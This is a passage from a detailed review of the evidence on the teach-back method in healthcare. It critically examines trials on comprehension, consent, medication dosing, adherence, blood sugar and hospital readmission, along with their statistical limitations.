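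| Both together | 96 | 73 | 76% |

The correction raised the number of patients who understood from 60 to 74. Yet a pass was now weaker evidence of understanding than it had been after the first attempt, because the number of patients who passed rose even faster, from 69 to 96. A clinician who looked only at the final results would think that almost everyone had understood, when about a quarter had not. Twelve of the patients who had not understood passed on their first attempt, so nobody corrected them.

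If the correction had worked for 25 of the 28 patients instead of 14, a final pass would have been slightly more reliable than a first one, at about 85%. The reliability of a final pass depends on how well patients learn from the correction and how easily they can repeat it without understanding it.

If the clinician keeps going until everyone passes, the final result gives no information about any individual patient. The chance that someone who passed understands is just the share of all patients who understand by the end. Repeating the process until the patient answers correctly will always end in a correct answer unless somebody gives up. This limits what we can learn from the fact that, by White's account, all of Kripalani's participants eventually showed that they understood the consent information. The number of rounds is more informative. Every patient in Press and colleagues' study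 could use an inhaler after two rounds, when some might have needed five.

Some researchers limit the number of attempts, which makes it possible to fail. In *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, staff teach and test potential participants again if they get something wrong, but anyone who can't pass after three attempts is not eligible for the study. *Little research done for low literacy and consent*, a trade article, reports a study in which comprehension among people with limited health literacy rose from 33% on the first pass to 90% after three rounds. Comprehension still fell short for some of them, and the 90% may include people who had only heard the answer three times.

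Hospitals and researchers who use teach-back should therefore record the first attempt as well as the last. The chart entry "patient verbalized understanding" could describe either a woman who got everything right on the first try or a man who needed four tries to get the last point right. In the invented example, their chances of understanding would be very different, and a follow-up phone call would be much more useful to the man.

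### Making false passes rarer

People who don't understand can pass the check by repeating the clinician's words, giving an answer vague enough for a generous listener to accept, picking up the answer from the question, or guessing. Different changes to the check make each of these harder.

Guessing is easiest when the question offers a choice. On a true-or-false question, someone who knows nothing will guess right half the time. With *f* at 50% and the other values as before, the chance that a correct answer reflects understanding falls from 83% to 74%. An open question such as "What will you do if you miss a tablet?" is harder to guess because it has far more possible wrong answers.

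An open question can still be too broad. If a nurse says, "Tell me about your medicine", the patient can talk fluently about the parts he knows and avoid the rest. He has to commit to an answer when the question is about one decision, like the one about Tuesday's forgotten warfarin tablet. If the nurse had instead asked, "So you wouldn't take two, would you?", he could have passed by saying no.

Some specific questions are easy because patients may already know the answer. White's heart-failure patients had to name salty foods to avoid, and 98% did so correctly in hospital, but many people could name a few salty foods without any teaching. The correct answers show that the patients knew this, but they are little evidence that the nurse's explanation worked. Asking a patient which foods in his own kitchen he plans to give up would be a better test of the explanation.

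Asking people to use their own words makes parroting harder, but it also makes the check harder for some people who do understand. A patient speaking a second language may understand an instruction but only be able to express it in the nurse's phrase. Suppose the requirement cuts the false-pass rate from 30% to 10% but also cuts the pass rate among people who understand from 95% to 85%. A patient who passes then has a 93% chance of having understood, up from 83%. But nine of the 60 patients who understand now fail, compared with three before, and have to sit through an explanation they didn't need. That is usually a good trade, although a clinician could avoid some of these failures by letting the patient show her the answer or by bringing in an interpreter.

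A second question on the same point can help too. If 30% of people who don't understand would pass each question, and passing one did not change their chance of passing the other, only 9% would pass both. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because a person who bluffs well once will probably do it again. Two questions help more if they require different knowledge, such as what to do after a missed tablet and why taking two is dangerous.

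Waiting before asking for a restatement is probably the best way to catch people who are only repeating a correction they have just heard. This is an inference, because Thiede and Anderson's experiments tested how well students judged themselves, not how well a listener judged them. But if details fade first and people then have to rely on the gist, a patient who never had the gist will find it harder to pass after ten minutes than after ten seconds. The full run-through at the end of the warfarin example gave the nurse a short delay of this kind.

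## Effects on knowledge, consent and adherence

Researchers evaluate teach-back by giving the same test afterwards to patients who did it and patients who didn't, because a patient's final answer in a teach-back can't show that the method works. The teach-back group usually does better, but how much better depends on how soon the test comes and what the other group received instead.

### Knowledge after a visit

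The strongest evidence on emergency discharge comes from a 2015 trial by Griffey and colleagues, which randomly assigned 408 patients with limited health literacy to receive standard discharge instructions with or without teach-back. Talevski and colleagues rate the trial as strong and report that the teach-back group better understood their medicines, home care and follow-up. They give only p-values, which show that the gains were unlikely to be due to chance but not how large they were. However, they also list comprehension and satisfaction among the outcomes that did not differ between the groups. The most likely explanation is that Griffey and colleagues measured comprehension in several ways and teach-back improved only some of those measures.

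Slater and colleagues (2017) give a better idea of the size of the effect. They compared 105 emergency patients whose nurses used teach-back with 104 who got the usual instructions. The teach-back patients recalled 82.1% of their discharge information and the others 70.0%, so they forgot or got wrong about 18% rather than 30%. That would be a large benefit for a minute or two of a nurse's time. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and Talevski and colleagues rate the study as weak. The nurses had also just had training and may have explained everything more carefully as a result, which would have raised recall even without teach-back.

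Kandula and colleagues (2011) showed two video lessons about type 2 diabetes to 171 patients with the disease, 58 of whom also did teach-back. Those 58 remembered more than the other 113 immediately afterwards, but had no advantage two weeks later. The first test alone would have suggested that teach-back worked. This was another weak study without random assignment, and it was small enough to miss a modest lasting benefit.

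Many studies have no later test of what patients remember. Of the 20 studies that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, 11 measured outcomes straight after the teaching. If the test covers the same points, patients in the teach-back group have already practised the answers, while those in the comparison group are seeing the questions for the first time. The teach-back group's higher scores are real, but they partly reflect practice and are a poor guide to what patients will know at home the following week.

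### A telephone helpline

In a larger trial, teach-back made no clear difference. Morony, Weir and colleagues (2018), in *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, studied 15 nurses at an Australian pregnancy and parenting helpline and surveyed 637 callers about a week after their calls. All the nurses first took calls in their usual way. One randomly chosen group attended a two-hour workshop on teach-back after two weeks, and the rest after four. This design, called a stepped wedge, eventually gives every nurse the training. But most of the teach-back calls come late in the trial, so the researchers have to separate the effect of teach-back from anything else that changed over the seven weeks.

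The main outcome was whether callers felt they had enough information to know what to do. Of those who spoke to a nurse trained in teach-back, 45.5% gave the highest rating, compared with 40.2% of the others. But ratings were already rising week by week, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers allowed for this. The odds of a top rating were then 0.77 times as high with teach-back as without it (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.37), which is compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

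The nurses in Morony and colleagues' trial thought that teach-back was working very well, but callers didn't report similar improvements. The nurses rated themselves after each call, and after the training the odds that they would call their own communication "extremely" effective more than doubled, as did the odds that they would give the caller's understanding the top rating. Both effects grew as the trial went on. Callers were not clearly more likely even to agree fully that the nurse had checked their understanding, which teach-back should have made obvious to them.

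This trial does not prove that teach-back fails. The nurses reported not using it in about 30% of the calls they took after the training. They had also started reflecting on each call before the first measurements, which may have improved their communication with all callers, including those in the comparison group. Most importantly, the researchers had no test of what callers knew. Because each call was about something different, they could only ask callers for their opinions, and a caller can be satisfied with advice they have misunderstood.

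The results were more encouraging for the 127 callers who often needed help to read health information. After speaking to a trained nurse, 76.7% of them gave the top rating to their confidence in managing the problem, compared with 53.7% after an ordinary call. It is plausible that these callers would gain most, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the researchers examined about a dozen outcomes, so a few near misses would be expected by chance. These callers also seemed more likely to phone the helpline again if their nurse was trained (43% against 28%, p = 0.10), perhaps because they had come to trust it or were still unsure what to do.

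### Consent

A patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to understand its risks when she signs the form. Remembering them a month later is much less important. Testing people straight after the conversation is therefore about right for a study of consent, although it is a weakness in a study of diabetes education. A person who must approve an AI system's plan is in a similar position to the surgical patient, because they decide within minutes of hearing the explanation.

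Morony and colleagues cite two earlier randomized trials in which teach-back was effective in obtaining informed consent. What a surgeon should do as a result is less clear, because researchers call procedures as different as a true-or-false quiz and a full spoken restatement "teach-back".

Better understanding also wouldn't necessarily change what patients decide. Someone who has understood the risks of a hip replacement may want it just as much as before. Researchers therefore have to judge the method by testing comprehension directly, not by counting how many patients sign the consent form.

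### Adherence and self-care

There is less evidence on whether patients go on to do what they have explained. *The effectiveness of the teach-back method on adherence and self-management* (Dinh, Bonner and colleagues, 2016) reviewed ten studies of adults with chronic diseases (twelve, according to the abstract). Only one measured whether patients kept to their medicines and diet.

That study was a randomized trial by Negarandeh and colleagues (2013) at a diabetes clinic in Iran, with patients who had low health literacy. Talevski and colleagues count 43 patients in the teach-back group and 40 in the comparison group. A nurse gave the teach-back group three 20-minute lessons and an information sheet to take home, while the comparison group got usual care. Six weeks after the lessons, the teach-back group knew more about diabetes and scored higher on adherence to medicines and diet.

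Six weeks is long enough for the result to be useful, and a difference this clear in a group of 83 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison group missed an hour of teaching as well as the teach-back, and the hour with a nurse might have helped on its own. It is also hard to measure how well people keep to a diet except by asking them. Patients who have told a nurse in three lessons what they should eat know which answer the nurse hopes to hear, so teach-back may improve reported adherence more than actual adherence.

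George and colleagues (2018) had pharmacists counsel 98 people with diabetes in India, using teach-back and an information leaflet. Two months later, adherence had improved among patients who started with low or medium adherence and stayed high among those who started high. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the counselling. The same pattern would appear if the counselling had done nothing. Some patients score low because they are having a bad month, and they tend to score higher the next time, while patients who start in the top group cannot move higher.

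Other trials have found better self-care after two or three months. Mahmoudirad and colleagues (2015) studied 70 diabetic patients, and the teach-back group scored 29.3 for foot care, compared with 19.2 in the comparison group. Mollazadeh and Maslakpak (2018) found a smaller gap, 82.5 against 74.4, in self-care among 84 kidney transplant patients. However, the diabetic patients had up to three 45-minute sessions and the transplant patients had five one-hour sessions. These were courses that used teach-back, so they provide little evidence about what a doctor could achieve with a two-minute check at the end of an appointment.

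Teach-back's advantage can vanish when the comparison group also gets a proper course. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) describes a trial by Zelhagh and colleagues (2026) that divided 60 children with type 1 diabetes and their mothers into three equal groups. One group had four teach-back sessions, one had multimedia education, and one had the hospital's routine teaching. Self-care scores started at about 34 in all three groups. After a month, the teach-back group scored about 25 points higher than the routine group, a very large difference, but less than two points higher than the multimedia group, which could easily be chance. Blood sugar followed the same pattern. The trial suggests that much of the gain came from getting a proper course of either kind, but with only 20 families per group, it can't show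 that the two courses are equally good.

### Parents giving medicine at home

The most convincing results come from parents and other caregivers measuring liquid medicine for a child, because researchers can watch them do it. Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials, published between 2008 and 2026, with 1,299 participants. They graded the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low, and rated it moderate for safer dosing and lower for every other outcome.

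That grade is based on two American trials. Yin and colleagues (2008) studied 245 caregivers at a children's emergency department and counted a dose as wrong if it was more than 20% off. Among caregivers giving a medicine every day, 5.4% of the teach-back group made such an error, compared with 47.8% of the standard counselling group. For medicines given only when needed, the figures were 15.6% and 40.0%.

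Carroll and colleagues (2024) assigned 198 caregivers whose children were leaving hospital with a new liquid medicine to a teach-back group or a comparison group, and checked their dosing at home about two days later. In the teach-back group, 30.4% made some kind of error, compared with 54.2% in the comparison group. Most of these errors were probably small, since the average dose was off by 1.0% in one group and 3.3% in the other. Yin and colleagues' result is more important for safety because it concerns errors of more than 20%, which are more likely to harm a small child.

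Carroll and colleagues also asked caregivers what they knew about the medicine. The teach-back group was better at stating the dose and how long to give it, and far better at naming two side effects (78.9% against 18.8%). They were no better at giving the medicine's name, its purpose, how often to give it or how to store it. Ordinary counselling may hardly have covered side effects, which would explain the wide gap. Caregivers also answered the survey at home, where those in the teach-back group may have looked at their illustrated instructions. Parents who do this will probably also look up the dose when giving the medicine, which is good for the child, but the survey wasn't purely a test of what they had learned.

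The evidence on knowledge is weaker than the evidence on dosing, partly because so many people dropped out. Naureckas Li and colleagues (2020) telephoned parents two to three days after an emergency visit and asked what a safe dose of acetaminophen or ibuprofen would be. They got answers from only 35 of the 66 parents in the teach-back group and 62 of the 83 in the comparison group. Of the parents who answered, 71% of the teach-back group were correct, compared with 45% of the comparison group. If every parent they missed had answered wrongly, the results would have been almost the same, at 38% and 34%. That assumption is harsh, and the true difference is probably somewhere in between.

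Şenol and colleagues made 14 assessments of bias across the nine trials. They judged five results to be at high risk and had some concerns about the other nine. Common reasons were missing data and outcomes reported by parents who knew which teaching they had received. The second problem affects the observed doses less, because wanting to please the researcher doesn't help a parent read a syringe correctly.

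### Separating teach-back from the rest of the package

In all three of these medicine trials, the researchers combined teach-back with other changes, which is called a bundled or multicomponent intervention. The table compares these trials with two studies in which teach-back was the only addition.

| Study | What the teach-back group received beyond the comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
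| Yin 2008 | Plain language, picture instructions made for each patient, a demonstration of the dose, a standard dosing tool and teach-back | Far fewer dosing errors |
| Naureckas Li 2020 | Plain language, a simplified handout, a dosing syringe and teach-back | More parents knew a safe dose |
| Carroll 2024 | Picture instructions, a demonstration of the dose, teach-back and show-back | Fewer dosing errors |
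| Kandula 2011 | Teach-back | Better recall at once, but not after two weeks |
| Chen 2018 | Teach-back | No significant difference |

A parent who goes home with the right syringe and a picture of the dose could easily make fewer mistakes even if nobody had asked her to explain anything, and the bundled trials don't rule this out. They are good evidence that a hospital should adopt the whole package, but they provide little evidence about the effect of teach-back alone. Teach-back is the cheapest part, so it is the one a hospital is most likely to pick.

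Sometimes teach-back is a very small part of the programme being tested. One of the nine trials in Şenol and colleagues' review tested a programme for preschool children with asthma that included home visits, phone calls and education at school. The published paper's title and abstract didn't mention teach-back, and the reviewers had to check the trial's protocol to confirm that the programme included it.

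The small trial by Chen and colleagues (2018) deserves more attention than its size suggests because it tested what teach-back adds to other counselling. They used visual aids to teach 85 caregivers of young children how much fluoride toothpaste to put on a brush, and had 43 of them do teach-back as well. Everyone got the same visual counselling, so any difference between the groups would have to come from teach-back or from chance. The caregivers as a whole came closer to the right amount after seeing the visual aids. The teach-back group came closer than the other group, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.40).

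The conditions favoured teach-back in two ways. The researchers measured the toothpaste immediately, when any benefit should be largest, and they looked at what caregivers did rather than what they reported doing. If teach-back accounted for most of the improvement in the medicine trials, one might expect a larger effect here.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a benefit. A trial with about 42 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a short conversation. It would usually miss a smaller benefit. The right amount of toothpaste is also easy to understand from a picture, whereas a parent with two medicines on different schedules has much more to misunderstand. Chen and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that teach-back adds much when the explanation is already clear and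 simple. It is weaker evidence about complicated instructions, which are the ones clinicians worry about most.

Schade and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with 78 preschool children in rural Brazil. They taught caregivers about brushing with either teach-back or standard guidance, and examined the children's teeth a week later. Teach-back led to less visible plaque than standard guidance only among children whose caregivers felt less able to make sense of life's demands but believed they controlled their child's health. A more general measure of oral hygiene improved equally with both kinds of teaching. Benefits found in only one subgroup often fail to replicate, so this trial needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

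### Why the reviews disagree

In their review, Talevski and colleagues report positive findings on the primary outcome in 19 of 20 studies and call teach-back's effectiveness "overwhelming". They tried to isolate its effect by excluding studies that combined it with other substantial measures.

The count allows for only one failure among the 20 studies, but at least two could be considered failures. Morony and colleagues found no effect on the primary outcome of their helpline trial. Kandula and colleagues' primary outcome, according to Talevski and colleagues themselves, was how well patients retained what they had learned, and teach-back hadn't improved this after two weeks. The review's table also presents the helpline trial's near-significant results for callers with inadequate health literacy as if they applied to callers in general. It lists improved satisfaction as another result of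 the trial, although Morony and colleagues found no such effect.

Counting successes also gives every study equal weight. Only nine of the 20 were randomized trials, and Talevski and colleagues rated seven of the 20 as weak. One study followed 52 emergency patients with no comparison group and reported that all of them clearly understood how to take their opioids, as they would after any completed teach-back. Talevski and colleagues could include only published studies, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the result. Researchers who find that a simple, popular technique made no difference may not write it up.

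Excluding studies that obviously bundled teach-back with other interventions didn't remove the problem either. In a study of 50 women with breast cancer, the teach-back group attended between eight and eleven sessions of up to two hours and ended up much happier than the comparison group. But between 12 and 22 hours of instruction and company could make someone happier for many reasons other than teach-back. In a Chinese trial with 260 nursing-home residents, which Talevski and colleagues rated as strong, the teach-back group scored far higher on health literacy, but the researchers had also held a monthly knowledge contest with prizes to reinforce what residents had learned.

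Other reviewers have been more cautious. Dinh and colleagues found positive effects on many outcomes, but these were not always statistically significant, and there was only limited evidence that patients retained what they learned. Yen and Leasure (2019), in *Use and Effectiveness of the Teach-Back Method in Patient Education*, concluded that the technique may be beneficial, but they had only five randomized trials and did not claim a definite link with better outcomes. In *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (2026), Rosa, Nardin and colleagues mapped 18 studies of heart patients. They report that knowledge, self-care and adherence improved most consistently, but that teach-back was often part of a larger programme. They did not try to estimate the size of any effect.

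The most demanding test so far is *Teach-Back in Clinical Communication* (Vick, Pace and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of randomized trials with adult patients and their caregivers. As Şenol and colleagues summarize it, the analysis found no consistent effect on knowledge, but it did find improvements in self-efficacy (people's confidence that they can manage their own care) and in adherence to certain health behaviours. The certainty of these findings was low to very low, and results varied widely between trials.

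This pattern is odd because teach-back is supposed to work by correcting what people know, so knowledge should improve first and behaviour should follow. The evidence doesn't settle which of at least three explanations is right. Knowledge may have improved in ways that some tests didn't detect, since each trial used its own questions and some asked about things the patients already knew. Teach-back may also help in another way, for instance because saying aloud "I'll take it with breakfast" makes a person more likely to do it. Or the gains may be partly an artefact of self-report, which would weaken the case for teach-back.

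In a trial by Ghoneim and Fathalla (2018) of 60 mothers learning to care at home for children with heart disease, those who did teach-back reported more confidence than those who had routine teaching. Şenol and colleagues judged this result to be at high risk of bias and rated the evidence on confidence as very low in certainty. Confidence is self-reported, and people know whether they did teach-back, so those who had extra attention from a friendly nurse may give higher ratings out of gratitude. Higher confidence without more knowledge isn't obviously an improvement, because a mother who is wrong about a dose is safer if she is unsure enough to ring the ward.

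Some flaws in the trials could instead hide a real benefit. None of the 20 studies in Talevski and colleagues' review checked whether staff carried out teach-back as intended. If staff used it as rarely as the residents in Feinberg and colleagues' study, some of these trials may have compared occasional teach-back with none. Shersher and colleagues call for a standard definition of teach-back so that researchers can repeat each other's work.

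AHRQ's *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings* calls teach-back "a proven strategy" for making sure that patients understand, but "proven" is too strong. Patients who do teach-back probably know somewhat more soon afterwards, and packages that include it help parents measure medicine more accurately. It is still unknown how much of either benefit would remain if the comparison group had the same materials and the same amount of the nurse's time.

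Şenol and colleagues ask for trials that isolate teach-back from everything delivered with it. Chen and colleagues matched the materials, but a patient who does teach-back also spends longer with the nurse and hears the difficult points again. In a fairer comparison, the nurse would go through the explanation twice with every patient in the other group, without asking them to say anything back. If the teach-back patients still did better some weeks later, when a researcher who didn't know their group watched them measure out a dose, the restating and correcting would have to be the cause.

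## Effects on health and hospital readmission

Knowing more about a treatment doesn't necessarily make a patient healthier. Researchers have looked for teach-back's effects on health mostly by measuring blood sugar in people with diabetes, or by counting how many people with heart failure return to hospital within a month of discharge.

### Blood sugar when doctors check understanding

For *Closing the loop*, Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded 38 doctors at a public hospital in San Francisco as they saw 74 patients with diabetes and low health literacy. The doctors introduced 124 new concepts and checked the patient's recall or understanding of 15 of them (12%). These checks took place in 12 of 61 visits.

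The researchers then looked up each patient's HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. Higher readings are worse, and doctors commonly aim for 7%. The average was 8.6%, and the researchers counted anything up to that level as good control. After they adjusted for other differences between patients, the odds of good control were 15.15 times as high when the doctor had checked understanding (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 110.78).

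The odds ratio of 15.15 compares odds, which are the number of patients with good control divided by the number without it, so it doesn't mean that good control was 15 times as common. If half of the unchecked patients had good control, this ratio would mean that 94% of the checked patients did. The bottom of the interval would mean 67% and the top 99%, so the true association could be moderate or very large.

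The interval is this wide because so few doctors checked. The odds ratio before adjustment was 8.96. The published figures imply that 11 of the 12 patients whose doctors checked had good control, compared with 27 of the 49 others. If one of those 11 had lacked good control, the odds ratio would have fallen to about 4 and would no longer have been statistically significant.

It is also unclear what caused what. A blood sugar reading taken around the time of a visit mostly reflects the months before, so one conversation can't explain it. At best, the recorded check is a sign of how that doctor usually talks to patients, and a doctor who checks understanding may do other things well too. Or a patient whose blood sugar is under control may need less done at each visit, which leaves the doctor time to check. The study is good evidence that these doctors rarely checked and a reason to run trials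 of teach-back, but it doesn't show whether teach-back lowers blood sugar, or by how much.

### Passing the questions and staying out of hospital

White studied 276 patients aged 65 or over who were hospitalized in San Francisco with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body. Their average age was 80. One of two nurses taught each patient for an average of 34 minutes, then asked for four things: the name of their water pill, how much weight gain they would report to their doctor (a sudden gain usually means that fluid is building up), which salty foods they needed to avoid, and three or four warning signs that should make them call.

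Patients passed if they got at least three of the four right, and 233 (84.4%) did. The team reached 188 patients by phone about a week after they went home, and 145 of those (77.1%) passed. The second figure may be too high, because the other 88 patients included some who had died, moved to another facility or refused to take part. If none of those 88 would have passed, the pass rate would be 53%.

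| Question | Correct in hospital | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the water pill | 94% | 91% |
| Weight gain to report | 86% | 75% |
| Salty foods to avoid | 98% | 99% |
| Warning signs | 79% | 86% |

Only the answer about weight got significantly worse, which is unfortunate because patients can measure their weight at home before they feel ill. The improvement on warning signs may have come from the nurses' reteaching, or healthier patients may have been easier to reach by phone.

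Patients who passed in hospital had received an average of 36 minutes of teaching, compared with 28 minutes for those who failed. All 17 patients who received an hour or more passed. White reasonably concludes that patients need enough time, but the nurses didn't set the length at random. Very ill patients might tire sooner, which would shorten their lessons, and also answer worse.

Within 30 days, 34 of the 233 patients who had passed (14.6%) were back in hospital, compared with seven of the 43 who had failed (16.3%). This difference is tiny, but the sample was too small to rule out a large one in either direction. The data are consistent with a readmission rate among those who passed that is roughly 14 percentage points lower to 10 points higher. If one fewer of the 43 had come back, their rate would have been 14.0%, below that of the patients who passed.

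The questions were about heart failure, so passing might predict readmission for heart failure better than readmission in general. Three of the 43 patients who failed (7.0%) were readmitted for heart failure, compared with six of the 233 who passed (2.6%). White calls this a trend, but nine readmissions are too few to establish one (p = 0.15).

White's study gives almost no information about whether teach-back prevents readmission, because all 276 patients did teach-back and there was no control group. It tested whether patients who answered correctly were readmitted less often than those who answered wrongly. But the nurses kept teaching patients who answered wrongly until they understood. If that worked perfectly, both groups went home understanding the same things and should have been readmitted at the same rate. They would also have been readmitted at the same rate if knowing the answers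 made no difference.

### Readmission with and without teach-back

Studies that do make this comparison often report large benefits. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Discharge Education With the Teach-Back Method on 30-Day Readmission*, found five studies and pooled three of them. The odds of readmission within 30 days were 0.55 times as high with teach-back as with usual care (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.91). The 45% reduction in readmission they describe is a reduction in the odds. If 20% of patients would be readmitted with usual care, about 12% would be with teach-back.

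A team that included some of the same researchers later pooled six studies of heart failure patients. In *Effectiveness of discharge education using teach-back method on readmission among heart failure*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2023) reported an odds ratio of 0.40 for readmission, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.94.

The quality of the studies is a bigger problem than the width of these intervals. The earlier meta-analysis found a high risk of selection bias, meaning the patients who got teach-back may have been more likely to stay well anyway. Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance but does not correct this bias. In the later review, only two of the seven studies scored well for overall risk of bias.

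Some hospitals have seen readmission fall by more than half after introducing programmes that include teach-back. Rosa and colleagues describe a fall from 27.0% to 10.2% in a heart failure programme and from 25.8% to 12.0% in a bypass surgery programme. At a rural hospital, a new discharge plan for heart failure patients was followed by a 36.9% reduction. All three programmes combined teach-back with other measures. The bypass programme, for example, also booked a follow-up visit with a cardiologist. The hospitals also compared their readmission rates with their own earlier rates, and they may have started these programmes after a period of unusually high readmission that would have ended anyway.

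Rosa and colleagues conclude that teach-back is more likely to affect readmission as part of a structured programme, and that its effect when used alone is uncertain. The other parts of the programme could just as well account for any effect on readmission. *A State-of-the-Art Review of Teach-Back*, which covers heart failure patients and their families, also found mixed effects on patients' outcomes. According to that review, few of the studies had a comparison group, and few investigators described how they carried out teach-back.

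Smaller studies that focus on teaching patients have been less impressive. Awoke and colleagues (2019), in *A quasi-experimental study examining a nurse-led education program*, taught 29 heart failure patients at a hospital in the north-eastern United States. The patients knew more about their condition a week later and still did after 90 days, and they looked after themselves better, but readmission didn't fall significantly. With 29 patients, only a huge effect would have shown up. (Rosa and colleagues' table wrongly lists this as a study of 80 patients in Ethiopia.)

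A randomized trial in Seoul gives better evidence. In *Effects of discharge education using teach-back methods in patients with heart failure*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) assigned 100 patients to the usual discharge education, either alone or with a teach-back programme. A week after going home, the teach-back patients were better at looking after themselves, noticing symptoms and responding to them. But they had no fewer symptoms and were no less dependent on their caregivers. Over the first month, the two groups did not differ significantly in their unplanned use of health care, which included readmissions, emergency visits and other contacts with professionals.

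PEDro, a database that rates trials, gives Oh and colleagues' trial six out of ten. The trial lost points because allocation wasn't concealed in advance and because patients, teachers and assessors all knew who had received which education. These weaknesses could have exaggerated the improvement in self-care, which is easy to overstate. They are less likely to have hidden an effect on readmission, but the trial may have been too small to detect one. If 20% of the comparison group would have been readmitted and teach-back reduced the odds of readmission to 0.40 times that group's odds, a trial completed by 94 patients would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The readmission result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the meta-analyses.

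*The Effects of Group Education With the Teach-Back Method on Hospital Readmission* (Dastoom, Elahi and colleagues, 2016) reports another randomized trial, which enrolled 100 heart failure patients in Ahvaz, Iran, and analysed 91. Readmissions in the month after the teaching were much lower in the teach-back group, at 0.06 per patient (about three among 49 patients), than in the comparison group, at 0.38 per patient (about 16 among 42).

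But the teach-back patients also had small-group classes, a home visit within two days of discharge and a phone call after a week. A visitor may notice a patient's swollen ankles whether or not the patient can explain what they mean. The paper is also inconsistent. Its abstract reports a 56.2% reduction, from 44 readmissions to 21, which doesn't match the results table. The abstract also mentions two hospital systems and a minimum age of 50, while the methods section describes three hospitals and patients over 40. The trial therefore deserves much less weight than a trial of this design normally would.

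Teach-back may also help patients in ways that readmission rates don't measure. Rosa and colleagues cite two studies of Iranian heart failure patients in which quality of life was better three months later. In one of them, teach-back combined with a multimedia programme also reduced patients' anxiety about their hearts. Patients rated these outcomes themselves, so the results have the same problem as other self-reports, but reduced anxiety is a benefit in itself.

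### Surveys of people with diabetes

Surveys can cover far more patients than trials, but they rely on what patients remember about their appointments. Hong, Huo and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Patient-Provider Teach-Back Communication with Diabetic Outcomes*, used a national US survey to follow 2,901 adults with diabetes but no complications. They recorded patients' experience of teach-back in one year and their health in the next, so the teach-back at least came before the outcome.

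In the second year, 14.0% of patients with teach-back experience developed heart, kidney or eye complications, compared with 17.7% of patients without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.96). Their odds of being admitted to hospital for such a complication were about half those of the other patients (0.51, interval 0.29 to 0.88). The difference in hospital admissions of any kind was smaller and could have been due to chance (0.72, interval 0.47 to 1.09).

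The study's definition of teach-back makes these figures hard to interpret. Patients counted as having received teach-back only if they said that their providers always asked them to describe how they would follow instructions and that the instructions were always easy to understand. A patient whose providers always asked, but who sometimes found the instructions difficult, went into the comparison group. The study therefore partly compares patients who found their providers clear with patients who didn't. People who find instructions easy may also differ in other ways that protect their health.

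The speed of the benefit is another reason for caution. Diabetes usually damages the heart, kidneys and eyes over many years, and half of these patients had had it for at least seven. Many of the complications that doctors diagnosed in the second year must have begun before the survey started. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they had no HbA1c readings and did not know how well anyone carried out teach-back. They still estimate that using it with all such patients would save $11.9 billion a year, a figure that depends on teach-back having caused the whole difference in spending.

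They also cite earlier work that found a 12% to 36% lower risk of hospital admission among people with other chronic conditions. One source is their own 2019 matched cohort study of conditions that good outpatient care can often keep from requiring a hospital stay. The other is a hospital's project to reduce readmission, and neither was a randomized trial.

### Children with asthma and diabetes

Two of the randomized trials that Şenol and colleagues reviewed measured the health of children with asthma. Eakin and colleagues (2020) studied 398 preschool children attending programmes that provided asthma education. One group received only that education, and the other also received a family programme at home that included teach-back. Children in the family programme needed fewer courses of steroid tablets or syrup than the other group, and their odds of going into hospital were 0.36 times as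 high (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.61). Their asthma control scores also improved by about six points more, on a scale where doctors consider a change of ten meaningful for an individual child.

The family programme had good results, but teach-back was only one component of it. In a much smaller trial by Frey and colleagues (2025), about 13 of the 26 families received teach-back, show-back, colour-coded medicine labels and two video follow-ups. Symptoms improved in both groups, and urgent care use did not clearly fall.

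The diabetes trial by Zelhagh and colleagues (2026), which found similar self-care after teach-back and multimedia lessons, also measured HbA1c. Three months after the teaching, the average had fallen from 8.53% to 5.60% in the teach-back group and from 8.54% to 5.66% in the multimedia group. With routine teaching, it fell from 8.17% to 7.84%.

A fall of 2.9 percentage points is hard to believe. A reading of 5.6% is normal for a child without diabetes, but these children had type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. Red blood cells live for about four months, so a test at three months still partly reflects blood sugar from before the lessons. For the average reading to be 5.6% by then, the children's blood sugar would have had to become normal almost immediately and stay normal. Şenol and colleagues checked the figures against the original publication and found no information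 on changes in treatment that could explain the fall.

Other attempts to lower HbA1c through education have had far smaller effects. *Effectiveness of a structured educational intervention using psychological delivery methods in children* describes a trial with 362 children at 28 diabetes services. After a year, HbA1c differed by 0.11 points between the groups, and the confidence interval excluded a fall of more than 0.28 points. Only 53% of the families offered the course attended any of it, so the trial may underestimate the effect of education, but probably not by a factor of ten. *Impact of technology-based interventions for children and young people with type 1* reviewed ten randomized trials of tools such as text messages and phone apps. Seven found no effect on HbA1c and two found a benefit.

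Zelhagh and colleagues' figures might reflect changes in insulin doses, or an error in measurement or reporting. Even if the figures are correct, they don't show that teach-back works better than multimedia lessons, since HbA1c fell equally in both groups.

### From understanding to health

Better understanding keeps a patient out of hospital only if several things happen in turn. The patient must have misunderstood something that matters, and the teach-back must correct the misunderstanding. She must later remember the correct information, recognize when to use it, and be willing and able to act on it. Her action must then prevent the problem that would have put her in hospital.

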